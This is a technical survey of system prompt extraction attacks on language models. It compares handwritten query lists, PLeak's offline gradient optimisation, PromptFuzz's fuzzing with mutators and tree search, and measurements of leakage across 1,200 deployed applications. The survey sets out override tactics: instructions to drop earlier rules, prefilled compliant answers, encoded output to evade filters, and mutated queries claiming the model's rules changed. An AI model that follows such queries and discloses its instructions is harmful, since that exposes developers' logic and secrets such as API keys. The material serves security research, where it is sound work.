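# Black-box system prompt leakage attacks: fuzzing, reasoning-based refinement and reinforcement learning compared

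## System prompts, leakage and the attacker who can only send queries

A system prompt is text that a developer gives a language model ahead of any user messages. It sets the model's role, the format of its answers, the tools it may call and the requests it should refuse. Many companies build products such as travel planners and coding assistants by writing a page or more of these instructions for a general model. Users normally never see them. System prompt leakage occurs when the model discloses this text in its output, and extraction is the attempt to cause it. Early attackers wrote their requests by hand. Researchers have since built programs that search for attack queries, the user messages that make a model disclose its system prompt.

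The application prepends the system prompt to every user message, so the model (the target model, from the attacker's side) receives both as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, liken the system prompt to the core logic of an ordinary program, with the language model as the engine that runs it. The likeness fails at one point. Ordinary software keeps its code apart from what the user types, whereas here both are text in the same input. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of each output token as

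$$P(r_t \mid s, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's query and the *r* terms the answer so far. Nothing in the expression separates text that the model may use from text that it may show. Some chat models do receive special markers between the two parts, but markers alone have not kept the secret: Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, recovered at least 90% of the tokens in 86% of the prompts that they placed behind GPT-4.

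Language models are also good at copying, partly because of components called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) tested how far such heads explain why small models sometimes parrot a user's message. They chose messages that had not triggered parroting and forced the answer to begin with the message's first five tokens. Gemma 3n, a small Google model, then copied at least 40% of the message in about four runs out of ten. In a separate test on messages prone to parroting, switching off the 16 strongest copying heads cut Gemma's parroting rate from 4.97% to zero, while switching off 16 random heads only reduced it to 4.65%.

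Those experiments involved no attacker and no system prompt, so they help explain how a model continues copying but not how an attack query starts it. Yang and colleagues partly explain the start. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that successful attacks tended to coincide with low attention to the developer's defensive instruction and high attention to the attack query, from the first output token onwards.

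### What a leak gives away

Yang and colleagues collected leaked prompts from commercial applications, and all of them contained functional logic, meaning the task descriptions and rules a competitor could use to rebuild the product. Some also contained workflow and tool details (5.1%), knowledge-base content (4.7%), developers' personal data (2.9%) or access secrets such as API keys (1.6%). The prompt of one popular travel planner included the developer's key for a mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

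Prompts for agents, which are systems that act through tools, contain more operational detail. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs several specialised subagents. The extracted text showed that one subagent may only read files and another must not run destructive git commands without an explicit request. An attacker who knows these conditions can write a request that appears to meet them.

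Sources disagree about how much system prompt leakage matters. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) treats prompts as the core assets of the developers who write them, and warns that a leaked prompt lets a malicious user replicate the whole service. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guidance page from the software-security foundation, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. This advice works well for keys and passwords, which can be stored elsewhere, but offers little to a developer whose product is the instructions themselves, since the model needs them in its input to follow them.

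System prompt extraction is closely related to prompt injection, which tries to override an application's instructions, and jailbreaking, which tries to get past a model's safety restrictions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that either technique can help an attacker reach the system prompt, but that success at one goal does not establish success at another. This caution applies to PromptFuzz, the main fuzzing tool in this field, because its developers built it to test prompt injection.

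Training-data extraction aims to recover text that a model learned during training. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied one learning method to both this problem and system prompt leakage. Against the open model OLMo, only 5.9% of its queries extracted text that matched the training data, compared with 0.1% or less of the handwritten queries tested. A system prompt is easier to extract because all of it is in the input each time the model answers.

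### The attacker and the search problem

An attacker with black-box access can send text and read the replies, but cannot see weights, gradients or token probabilities. Published threat models otherwise differ considerably. Zhang and colleagues allow about 100 queries per service, each in a fresh conversation. Zheng and colleagues allow 20 attempts per model, some of them several turns long, while Yang and colleagues set no limit. Nayan and colleagues describe an attacker who uses both refusals and answers to revise the next query.

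Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, study a setting that is harder for the attacker. An agent may show its user only a final answer or an on-screen action, and discard the reasoning and tool logs behind it. The attacker then has to work from a filtered trace of the response.

Nie and colleagues state the search problem compactly. Let *d* be the secret system prompt, *p* an attack query, and *u* the response that the target model *f* gives when it receives the two together. With a measure *M* of the similarity between two texts, the attacker wants

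$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} M(d, u), \qquad u = f([d, p]),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all possible queries. They add a harder version that asks for one universal query across a whole set of system prompts. A single query will rarely be the best choice for every prompt in the set, so in practice the goal is a high average.

The difficulty lies in *M*. Computing *M(d, u)* requires *d*, which is exactly what the attacker lacks.

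Offline search avoids this problem by developing attack queries against system prompts that the attacker already knows. Nie and colleagues took prompts from a public collection, used 88 to generate queries with each method, and tested the five best queries on 58 others. An attacker can do all of this on a private copy or account, with a precise score for every response, and contact the real application only to send the finished queries. Those queries may work less well there, because the unknown application may run a different model, have a much longer prompt or sit behind a filter.

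Live search adapts to the real target from the first query, so it has no such gap. However, the attacker has to judge success without seeing the real prompt. Attackers usually check whether different queries draw out the same text, since the model is then less likely to have made it up. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate how much of the secret an extraction contains by comparing it with the other extractions. They could check its estimates because they had planted the prompts themselves. When the classifier's confidence passed 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time for the models they plotted, except the small Alpaca-7B, at 80%. JustAsk, the agent that Zheng and colleagues built, also relies on consistency between attempts. A model that gives the same false or sanitised account every time would still pass these checks, and on a closed service the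 attacker has no easy way to find out.

The approaches differ in how they generate each new query. Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds altered inputs to a program until it fails. A fuzzer for attack queries starts with seed queries, applies mutators (here, instructions that make a language model rewrite a query), and keeps the variants whose responses score well. The results depend heavily on chance and are limited by the quality of the seeds and mutators.

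In reasoning-based refinement, a capable model reads the last query and the response to it, reasons about what went wrong, and writes a better query instead of relying on chance. The model's own weights don't change. Nie and colleagues built such an attacker from GPT-4o and ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. Li and colleagues' system, ExtraHerO, also refines its queries step by step, but against a live target.

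Reinforcement learning changes the attack model's weights. In LeakAgent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes queries and receives a reward for each, a number that reflects how close the response came to the target's system prompt. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model favours the kinds of query that received higher rewards. LeakAgent needs the true system prompt to compute the reward, so it has to train offline. Fuzzing and refinement could run offline or during an attack, but Nie and colleagues ran all three methods' searches offline in their experiments. JustAsk, which belongs to none of these families, picks from 28 ready-made strategies during the attack.

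### Measuring a leak

Whether an attack succeeded depends on the choice of *M*, and the common choices disagree more than their names suggest.

Exact match, as Das and colleagues define it, requires the response to be identical to the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a looser test, in which every sentence of the prompt must appear somewhere in the attacker's guess. Substring match requires the whole prompt to appear inside the response in one piece.

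ROUGE is a family of scores for shared word sequences. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues count 90% or more as an approximate match. Embedding similarity turns each text into a vector meant to capture its meaning and measures the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Das and colleagues set their threshold for success at 0.9. Human judgement is the remaining option, and often the only one when nobody outside the company knows the true prompt.

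The table shows scores for three possible responses to an invented twelve-word system prompt: "You are a cooking assistant. Suggest only vegetarian dishes. Never mention brands."

| Response | Exact match (Das and colleagues) | Substring match | ROUGE-L recall | Are all the instructions out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here are my instructions: You are a cooking assistant. Suggest only vegetarian dishes. Never mention brands." | No | Yes | 100% | Yes |
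| "I help people with cooking, I recommend meatless meals only, and I keep manufacturers out of it." | No | No | 17% | Yes |
| "As a cooking assistant, I can suggest vegetarian dishes such as lentil soup. What is in your kitchen?" | No | No | 50% | No |

The verbatim leak fails the strict exact match because it begins with a polite opening. The paraphrase reveals every rule but shares only two words with the original, "cooking" and "only". The third response just follows the prompt and never mentions the ban on brands, but its ROUGE-L recall is three times that of the paraphrase.

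Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better, but it can give a high score to a response that follows the secret prompt without revealing it. In one case reported by Nie and colleagues, the secret prompt told the model to act as an AI-assisted doctor, and the response offered, in that role, to diagnose a patient. A human rater scored the leak at 0.2 out of 1. Embedding similarity was 0.945, higher than the 0.900 for a near-verbatim leak in the same comparison, and a language model acting as judge gave 0.857. WES, the word-edit score that Nie and colleagues devised, was 0.102. They chose the examples to make the case for WES, so the comparison shows that the error occurs but not how often.

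The human rating is debatable too. The doctor response restates most of its prompt in the first person, and so does the "near-verbatim" leak, which the rater scored 0.9. Although the doctor response was treated as a failure, it would have been quite useful to someone who wanted to clone the application.

Li and colleagues found a worse case with a target sentence that told an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise the coming events. A version that told the agent to *refuse* each of those steps scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a reworded version that kept the meaning scored 27. They therefore also test whether a model running on the recovered prompt behaves like one running on the original, a comparison that depends far less on wording.

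The value of human judgments depends on the question the judges are asked. For live applications with unknown prompts, Nie and colleagues asked outside researchers whether the extracted text was related to the application. Fluent text on the right subject could pass that test even if the model had invented it.

Averages also need careful interpretation, because a mean similarity of 0.7 could come from an attack that copies seven prompts in ten whole and gets nothing from the rest, or from one that recovers most of every prompt but never a complete one. Nie and colleagues also ran each query ten times on each test prompt and kept the highest score. Picking the best response this way requires knowing the true prompt, so an attacker on a real application would have to choose among the responses some other way, and would sometimes choose wrongly.

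## Fixed query lists: what leaks without any search

An attacker can send each query from a ready-made list to the application and compare the replies, without running a search program. This takes very little effort, so an automated method is worth using only if it performs better.

### Handwritten queries and their paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues wrote five queries by hand. In the simplest, they asked the model to repeat what it had seen. In others, they told it to drop its earlier instructions, supplied the first words of a compliant answer, or imitated a transcript in which the model had already refused once. These five queries extracted most of the prompts in a development set. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase the five into 100 more, for a total of 105 that anyone could send unchanged to any application. Recovering one prompt this way cost less than a dollar on GPT-4. Recovering thousands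 would have cost far more, so for their own GPT-4 tests they used only the 15 queries that had worked best in development.

The attacker then has to choose one of the candidate texts. Zhang and colleagues use their classifier for this, a small language model called DeBERTa that they trained on 16,000 examples. Its input is one extraction followed by the others in a random order. Because the order should not matter, the attack averages the classifier's estimates over eight random orders.

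The attacker uses the extraction with the highest average as the guess. The attacker trains this model on prompts they already know, and then needs only the replies to use it on a new application.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 11 models and three collections of prompts. Averaged over the collections, the guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in 68% of cases for Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, and in 95% for Llama-2-chat-70B, the least resistant. GPT-4 averaged 86%, but its rate was 76% for machine-written task descriptions and 94% for role instructions of the kind that real applications use. The 90% threshold also somewhat overstates the attack's success. When the guess had to contain every sentence of the prompt word for word, the rate fell to 63% for GPT-4 and 60% for Llama-2-chat-70B. More capable models leaked slightly more often, but the correlation was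 only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 11 models.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and the test prompts contained no instruction against disclosure. But Zhang and colleagues also tried a translation-based variant of the attack on four commercial chat services. They got consistent text from all four, including Bing Chat, whose instructions told it to refuse to discuss its rules. They could check the result for Claude 3 Sonnet because a version of its system prompt was public. The extracted text lacked three sentences of that version and contained one extra. The same differences appeared in several languages, so they thought it plausible that the prompt had changed in the meantime.

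Das and colleagues returned to handwritten queries in 2025 with newer models. They wrote one query that gives step-by-step instructions for the output, one that includes examples of good and bad answers, and one that places the request between harmless questions. On a set of short role prompts, the three succeeded 97% to 99% of the time against GPT-4 but only 29% to 41% of the time against GPT-4.1. On a set of longer prompts, however, the step-by-step query's success rate rose from 45.5% on GPT-4 to 80% on GPT-4.1, so newer models do not always leak less. A fixed query's success rate can rise or fall sharply when the model behind an application changes, and the query's author may not be able to predict which will happen.

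Das and colleagues also appended a safety instruction to each system prompt. The attack success rate then dropped to 0% for all three kinds of query on both GPT models, but stayed between 65% and 75% on Google's Gemma-2. A sentence or two of instructions is therefore not enough to protect every model.

### Public queries against 1,200 live applications

Evidence from deployed applications is much less encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They took all their queries for this test from repositories where security enthusiasts post what has worked, and sent each query ten times to each application.

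Nobody outside these companies knows the true prompts, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a leak. If a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they looked for a query that produced suspected prompt text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten runs. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the case counted only if both judged it a leak.

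By this rule, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or about 89%. The rate was 81.0% on the most resistant platform and 93.5% on the least resistant. Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms in their results, so a developer can't use the figures to choose a platform.

The seven-in-ten rule tends to miss intermittent leaks, which a patient attacker could still exploit. A query that drew out the prompt half the time, at random, would reach seven successes in ten only about 17% of the time. The rule could also count invented instructions as a leak if the model repeated them consistently and the reviewers didn't notice. Developer confirmation is better evidence, but the published totals combine confirmed cases with those judged by the rule. They also count recognisable prompt content as a leak without scoring how complete it was, so the 89% shouldn't be compared with the 86% that Zhang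 and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

About 52% of the leaking applications, roughly 553, had instructions not to disclose the prompt. This figure alone doesn't show how much such instructions help, because the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak are unknown. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, about four in five of the applications with one would still have leaked.

This is hard to reconcile with the 0% that Das and colleagues measured on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The difference may partly be because they tried three kinds of query, while public repositories contain many varied queries. The platforms also run many different models, and an instruction can have little effect on some models, as the Gemma-2 results showed. Whatever the reasons, the field result is the better guide for developers because they can't control which queries people send.

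Most leaks exposed little beyond the application's logic. Only about 17 applications leaked credentials, and about 54 leaked workflow details. A further 0.8%, mostly on one platform, revealed the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection, which would help an attacker plan the next attempt. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers directly. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could reach the prompt, and some revoked exposed keys. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu classified the problem as a vulnerability, and both rated it medium severity.

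Yang and colleagues call their study the first large-scale measurement of prompt leakage in real applications. It seems to be the broadest, although others had run security tests on a similar scale within OpenAI's store. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes automated attacks on 1,000 custom GPTs, the applications that users build on ChatGPT, and links some of the failed attacks to defences such as keyword detection. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), only 0.47% of custom GPTs resisted all seven attacks tested. That figure combines all seven attacks, so it isn't a leakage rate. The few resistant GPTs ran on the same two base models as the 114 that failed every test, so the way developers had set them up must explain at least part of the difference.

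### PLeak: optimised on a substitute, replayed on the target

*PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimiser instead of a person to write the queries. In its method, PLeak, the attacker computes the queries on an open model, with full access to its weights, and then sends the finished queries to a closed application. PLeak falls between a fixed list and a search of the target because it searches offline, using gradients that an attacker with black-box access could not get from the target itself.

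The attacker starts with a small collection *D* of known system prompts, 16 by default, and a query *q* made of random tokens. For each system prompt *s*, the substitute model gives the probability that its answer will begin with the first *t* tokens of *s*. PLeak looks for the query that makes this as likely as possible across the collection, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(q, t) = -\sum_{s \in D} \frac{1}{t} \log \prod_{i=1}^{t} \Pr(s_i \mid s, q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

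For each position in the query, PLeak uses the gradient to estimate roughly how replacing the token there would change the loss. It shortlists the most promising replacements, computes the true loss for each and keeps the best one. It repeats this until no replacement lowers the loss.

An optimiser that targets the whole prompt from the start tends to get stuck on a mediocre query, so PLeak begins with the first 30 or 50 tokens and extends the target by the same number at each step. This suits language models because they are likely to continue a prompt once they have copied its beginning. The finished query has only 8 to 16 tokens and need not read as a sentence. Producing one for a 7-billion-parameter model took about two hours on one A100 graphics card.

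During the attack, PLeak sends several queries and compares the replies in pairs. It takes the longest passage of matching sentences as the system prompt. This is a simpler version of the consistency check that Zhang and colleagues used. In case the application filters its output, PLeak can also ask for the text in an altered form that the attacker then reverses.

Hui and colleagues first tested PLeak with the same model as substitute and target. Across five older open models (GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna) and five collections of prompts, it reproduced the system prompt exactly in 82% of cases on average. The rate depended on how the target generated its output. In one test on LLaMA-2, exact matches fell from 97% to 56% when the model sampled its output at random instead of searching for the likeliest sequence. Queries optimised on LLaMA-2 extracted the whole prompt from GPT-J,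 OPT and Falcon more than 90% of the time. They transferred less well between collections of prompts that were constructed differently, where the rate fell as low as 23%.

The researchers then tested four queries optimised on LLaMA-2 on 50 Poe applications. They picked applications with public system prompts so that they could check the answers. For comparison, they also ran the queries of Zhang and colleagues and an older handwritten set by Perez and Ribeiro, along with two jailbreak optimisers, GCG and AutoDAN, which they had adapted to prompt leakage.

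| Attack on 50 Poe applications | Whole prompt somewhere in the output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, handwritten | 16% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, handwritten | 24% | 20% |
| GCG, adapted | 10% | 8% |
| AutoDAN, adapted | 26% | 18% |
| PLeak, one query | 60% | 42% |
| PLeak, four queries | 72% | 68% |

Much of PLeak's lead may come from something other than optimisation. On Poe, PLeak also asked for the output in an altered form, which Hui and colleagues say raised the share of whole prompts recovered by around 50 percentage points on its own. Without that request, PLeak would have recovered something like 10% to 22%, no better than the 24% for the handwritten queries, which apparently didn't include it. A fairer test would have added the same request to every attack.

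The offline comparison has a similar weakness. GPT-J and OPT were not trained to follow requests, so a polite request is unlikely to work on them. On two of the collections, Perez and Ribeiro's handwritten queries extracted no whole prompts from GPT-J, while PLeak extracted nearly all of them. On Vicuna, which was trained on user conversations, the same queries reached 52% and 58%, against 80% and 81% for PLeak. PLeak's lead was much smaller on Vicuna, and the models behind commercial applications are far more like Vicuna than GPT-J in this respect.

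Das and colleagues later reported that their handwritten step-by-step query beat PLeak, with exact match rates of 87.4% against 72.8% on Llama and 71.5% against 59.5% on Falcon. However, they ran their query on Llama 3 and Falcon 3 but copied PLeak's scores from the original paper, which used LLaMA-2 and the first Falcon. The difference could therefore come from the models as easily as from the queries.

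### Where a search could still help

Public queries extracted system prompts from all but 136 (about 11%) of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested. A cleverer query could work on some of those 136. For the other 89%, search could at best recover a fuller text or get it in fewer attempts. An attacker who just wants to copy a typical application has little reason to spend hours on optimisation.

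Even a public list depends on some search, because many people tried many queries and posted the ones that worked. They can also add new queries when old ones stop working. An automated method is competing with this community, and a test against five queries from 2023 is weak evidence of whether it would do better.

Zheng and colleagues obtained what they judged to be the system prompts of all 41 models they tested in their main experiment, and simple requests were enough in 86% of those successes. Only closed models from the leading developers needed more elaborate, multi-turn approaches. Li and colleagues ran an existing attack against system prompts at five levels of complexity, and it recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed only part of its output. Search therefore has the most to offer against frontier models and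 agents with long prompts, but researchers have run many of their comparisons on short prompts and small open models.

Developers have a different reason to care about search, because an application that withstands a public list is only known to resist those particular queries. A keyword filter can produce this result without stopping other queries. When Hui and colleagues made PLeak avoid a blocked keyword, its new queries still recovered 65.7% of the prompts exactly, about as many as before. Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem with their own defence, AREA, which kept leakage low against prepared queries but weakened when an attacker could revise them over many rounds and keep the best results.

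## Fuzzing: how PromptFuzz mutates attack queries

A fuzzer automates the tedious work of revising a query over many rounds and keeping the best results. Miller and colleagues introduced fuzzing in 1990, when they fed random input to Unix programs. Later fuzzers, such as AFL, are more selective. AFL takes an input from a pool of seeds, changes it and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or executes code that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds the new input to the pool. Over time, the pool fills with inputs that reach further into the program.

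### From software to language models

Two parts of this procedure don't carry over to language models. Randomly changing characters in an English sentence mostly produces nonsense, which is unlikely to work as an attack. An outsider also can't see which parts of a model an input has reached, so the fuzzer has to rely on the model's response.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a replacement for each part. In its tool, GPTFuzz, a language model rewrites the seeds so that they remain readable, and a classifier judges the responses. GPTFuzz is built for jailbreaking, and its seeds are jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a gap for a harmful question. In every round, it picks a template, rewrites it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. It keeps the new template only if the classifier judges the response harmful.

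The classifier acts as the oracle, the part of a fuzzer that decides whether an attempt succeeded. To build one for *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the GPTFuzz paper, four researchers spent about three days labelling 7,700 responses by hand. A small language model trained on 80% of these labels then agreed with 96% of the rest.

GPTFuzz achieved success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when it started with templates that had failed. Those models are long out of date, but the rewriting operations are still in use. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes them as part of PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, and uses them alongside translation into Hindi. *VeriGrey* (2026) applies fuzzing to agents with a grey-box fuzzer, which uses partial knowledge of how the system works inside. It looks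 for injected text that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task rather than reveal its system prompt.

GPTFuzz also resembles a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and gives each one a fitness score. Selection picks fit candidates as parents, crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation makes a small random change to the offspring.

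*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to jailbreaks, despite the word "leak" in its title. The program starts with ten suffixes, short texts that it appends to harmful requests. To select a parent, it draws two or three suffixes at random and takes the fittest. For crossover, it cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps the ends. If the parents are *t₁t₂t₃t₄t₅* and *w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅* and the cut comes after the third token, the offspring are *t₁t₂t₃w₄w₅* and *w₁w₂w₃t₄t₅*. Mutation then replaces one randomly chosen token with another.

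A cut like this can break the grammar by joining half of one sentence to half of another. GPTFuzz avoids this by asking a language model to blend the two parents. The extra model call is probably worthwhile, since Anifer and colleagues found meaningful suffixes substantially more effective than meaningless tokens. However, their evidence comes only from jailbreaks.

### Preparation: ranking the seeds and mutators

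*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applies GPTFuzz's rewriting operations to prompt injection, using data from the online game Tensor Trust. Each player guards an access code and tries to steal other players' codes. A defence consists of one text that goes before the attacker's message, as a system prompt, and another that goes after it.

The researchers tested two tasks. Message extraction means getting the model to reveal the access code, while output hijacking means making it print "Access Granted" without the code. For each task they sampled 150 defences for the main test, 50 others for preparation and 80 attack queries as seeds. Message extraction is much closer to system prompt leakage, so its results matter more here.

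PromptFuzz first tests which seeds and mutators are worth using. It applies each of five mutators to each seed, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite it.

| Mutator | What GPT-3.5 does |
|---|---|
| Expand | Writes three sentences to go in front of the seed |
| Shorten | Condenses sentences that seem too long |
| Crossover | Blends two seeds into one query |
| Rephrase | Rewords sentences while keeping the overall meaning |
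| Generate similar | Writes a query in the same style with different content |

A seed is itself an attack on a language model, so GPT-3.5 might obey the seed instead of rewriting it. To prevent this, each mutator's instructions mark where the seed begins and ends and tell GPT-3.5 that it need not obey the seed.

Applying each of the five mutators to each of the 80 seeds produces 400 new queries, or mutants. PromptFuzz tries every mutant against all 50 preparation defences, which takes 400 × 50 = 20,000 queries to the target model. It then scores each seed by the average success of its five mutants and keeps the best 50 seeds. The seed's own success doesn't count, because a seed is only useful here if its mutants work. PromptFuzz also scores each mutator by the average success of all the mutants it produced, and saves the 20 most successful mutants from each one as examples for later.

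The ranking is fairly rough because GPT-3.5 can rewrite the same seed in many ways, but each mutator rewrites each seed only once. An unlucky set of five rewrites could eliminate a good seed, though keeping 50 of the 80 seeds reduces that risk.

### Focus: searching for better queries

PromptFuzz uses most of its budget in the second stage, which runs against the 150 main defences. In each round it chooses a seed, then picks a mutator at random, favouring those that did well in preparation. It selects the three of that mutator's saved examples that are closest in meaning to the seed and includes them in the instructions to GPT-3.5, which rewrites the seed. These few-shot examples show GPT-3.5 what has worked before, without changing its weights.

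The choice of seed is a search through a family tree. Each mutant sits below the query it came from, and each query has a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

ASR is the query's attack success rate, *n* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N* is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is larger for queries that have worked, and the second is larger for queries that the search has rarely tried. PromptFuzz starts at the top of the tree and moves to the highest-scoring child at each level.

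Suppose a parent has had 24 visits and has two children. The first has a success rate of 40% and 20 visits, so it scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96. The second has a success rate of 25% and four visits, so it scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51. The search picks the second child because its larger novelty bonus outweighs its lower success rate.

A plain tree search always continues down to a query with no descendants, so it never returns to a good query higher up. GPTFuzz and PromptFuzz both stop early with some probability, which in GPTFuzz is 10% at each step. GPTFuzz also reduces the reward for queries deep in the tree to keep the search from following one line of descent for too long.

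PromptFuzz chooses a seed, rewrites it, tries the resulting mutant against the 150 defences and calculates the share it beat. The total budget is 150,000 queries per task, which cost about $30 on GPT-3.5. Because each mutant can use up to 150 queries, this is enough to test only 1,000 mutants in full, or 866 if the budget includes the 20,000 preparation queries.

Yu and colleagues suggest that users could save money by stopping after about 2,000 queries, when results for output hijacking leveled off. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the setup, because if a query means one message to the target model, 2,000 would be enough for only 13 mutants and a tenth of the preparation stage. The term probably means something else here, so the figure is a poor basis for budgeting.

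### When to give up on a query

Many mutants are bad, and trying a bad one against all 150 defences wastes queries. PromptFuzz therefore stops some tests early. It compares each mutant with the best success rate so far, multiplied by a coefficient that the researchers set to 0.5. With 150 defences and a best rate of 0.6, the threshold is

$$150 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 45.$$

Yu and colleagues explain this number in two different ways. In their prose, PromptFuzz abandons a mutant once it has failed against 45 defences. In their pseudocode, PromptFuzz abandons a mutant once it could not reach 45 successes even by beating every remaining defence, which happens at its 106th failure.

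The two rules differ greatly, and the pseudocode version is much more plausible. Under the prose rule, PromptFuzz would discard a mutant that could beat 65% of the defences, because it would fail against about 52 of them, even though it was better than the current best. The search also could not begin, because the best rate starts at zero, which would set the limit at zero failures. The researchers report that a very small coefficient rarely triggers early termination, which is true of the pseudocode rule. Under the prose rule, a small coefficient would trigger it sooner. The team released its code, so anyone rerunning the experiment can check the rule there.

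If the pseudocode is right, early termination saves fewer queries than the prose suggests, because a mutant that never succeeds still uses 106 of its 150 queries. The rule may matter more for keeping weak mutants out of the seed pool. PromptFuzz doesn't add abandoned mutants to the pool, so a mutant in this example needs about 45 successes, half the best rate, to become a seed. Without this requirement, a mutant that beat just one defence would join the pool, and the search would select it repeatedly because of its novelty bonus.

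### Results on Tensor Trust

The target model was a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. The table gives the message-extraction results, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve chance. Coverage is the share of defences beaten by at least one of a method's queries.

| Method | Best single query | Best five queries together | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
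| GPTFuzz, adapted | 35.3% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| The 80 seeds | 20.7% | 44.0% | 74.7% |
| Five handwritten queries from another dataset | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| GCG, adapted | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

GPTFuzz is the fairest comparison, because Yu and colleagues gave it Tensor Trust attacks as seeds, a suitable oracle and the same query budget. PromptFuzz's best query beat nearly twice as many defences. The last two rows are much less informative. The handwritten queries came from a study of a different problem and mostly asked for the model's instructions, not for an access code. The GCG queries came from gradient searches on four small open models, while PromptFuzz had the advantage of searching on GPT-3.5 itself.

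The seeds are a better guide to what people can do because players wrote them for this game. Together, the 80 seeds beat 112 of the 150 defences, and PromptFuzz raised this to about 139. It made far more difference to the best single query, whose success rate more than tripled. A patient attacker with a good list of queries could therefore get most of the codes without fuzzing. Fuzzing would help more if the attacker could send only a few queries.

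The scores are probably a little optimistic. The researchers reported PromptFuzz's results on the same 150 defences it had searched against. PromptFuzz had no access to the text of these defences, but it tested perhaps a thousand queries against them and picked the best. Some of that success would be luck that wouldn't carry over to new defences. GPTFuzz had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the gap between their scores.

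### Seeds that all fail

To test whether PromptFuzz can do more than improve seeds that already work, Yu and colleagues ran it on only the 38 message-extraction defences that had resisted all 80 seeds. Its best query beat 23.7% of them, its best five together beat 41.2%, and at least one query extracted the code from 68.4% (26 of the 38).

The search can therefore produce queries that beat defences none of the original queries could. But concentrating on the hard defences doesn't seem to have helped. The main run left only about 11 of all 150 defences unbeaten, so it must have beaten at least 27 of these 38. Including easier defences may help because the results on them help identify which queries are worth developing further.

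The test also doesn't show that PromptFuzz can work without good seeds. The same 80 seeds had worked on the other 112 defences, so they were reasonable attacks that happened to fail here. Starting with seeds that had failed against every defence would be a much harder test.

Some of the best mutants came from seeds with very low success rates, and one message-extraction seed had a descendant that was ten times as successful. Ranking the seeds by their own success would have missed some of the best starting points, which supports judging them by their mutants, as PromptFuzz does. The mutants' family trees also give some idea of how the improvement happens. In one output-hijacking example, the expand mutator acted twice and added six sentences saying that the model's rules had changed. In another, it added programming text and gibberish that had no counterpart in the seed.

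### Which parts of PromptFuzz matter

Yu and colleagues also removed one component at a time and repeated the experiment.

| Version | Extraction: best query | Extraction: best five | Hijacking: best query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| No seed ranking | 58.9% | 76.2% | 41.3% |
| No mutator weights | 60.7% | 77.6% | 72.0% |
| No few-shot examples | 61.3% | 77.1% | 57.3% |
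| Random examples instead of similar ones | 62.7% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| No early termination | 60.9% | 73.6% | 40.7% |

On message extraction, removing any one component lowered the best query's success rate by two to six percentage points. The complete version's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs, so most of these drops could be chance. The drops for the best five queries are larger and more reliable, and removing early termination made the most difference.

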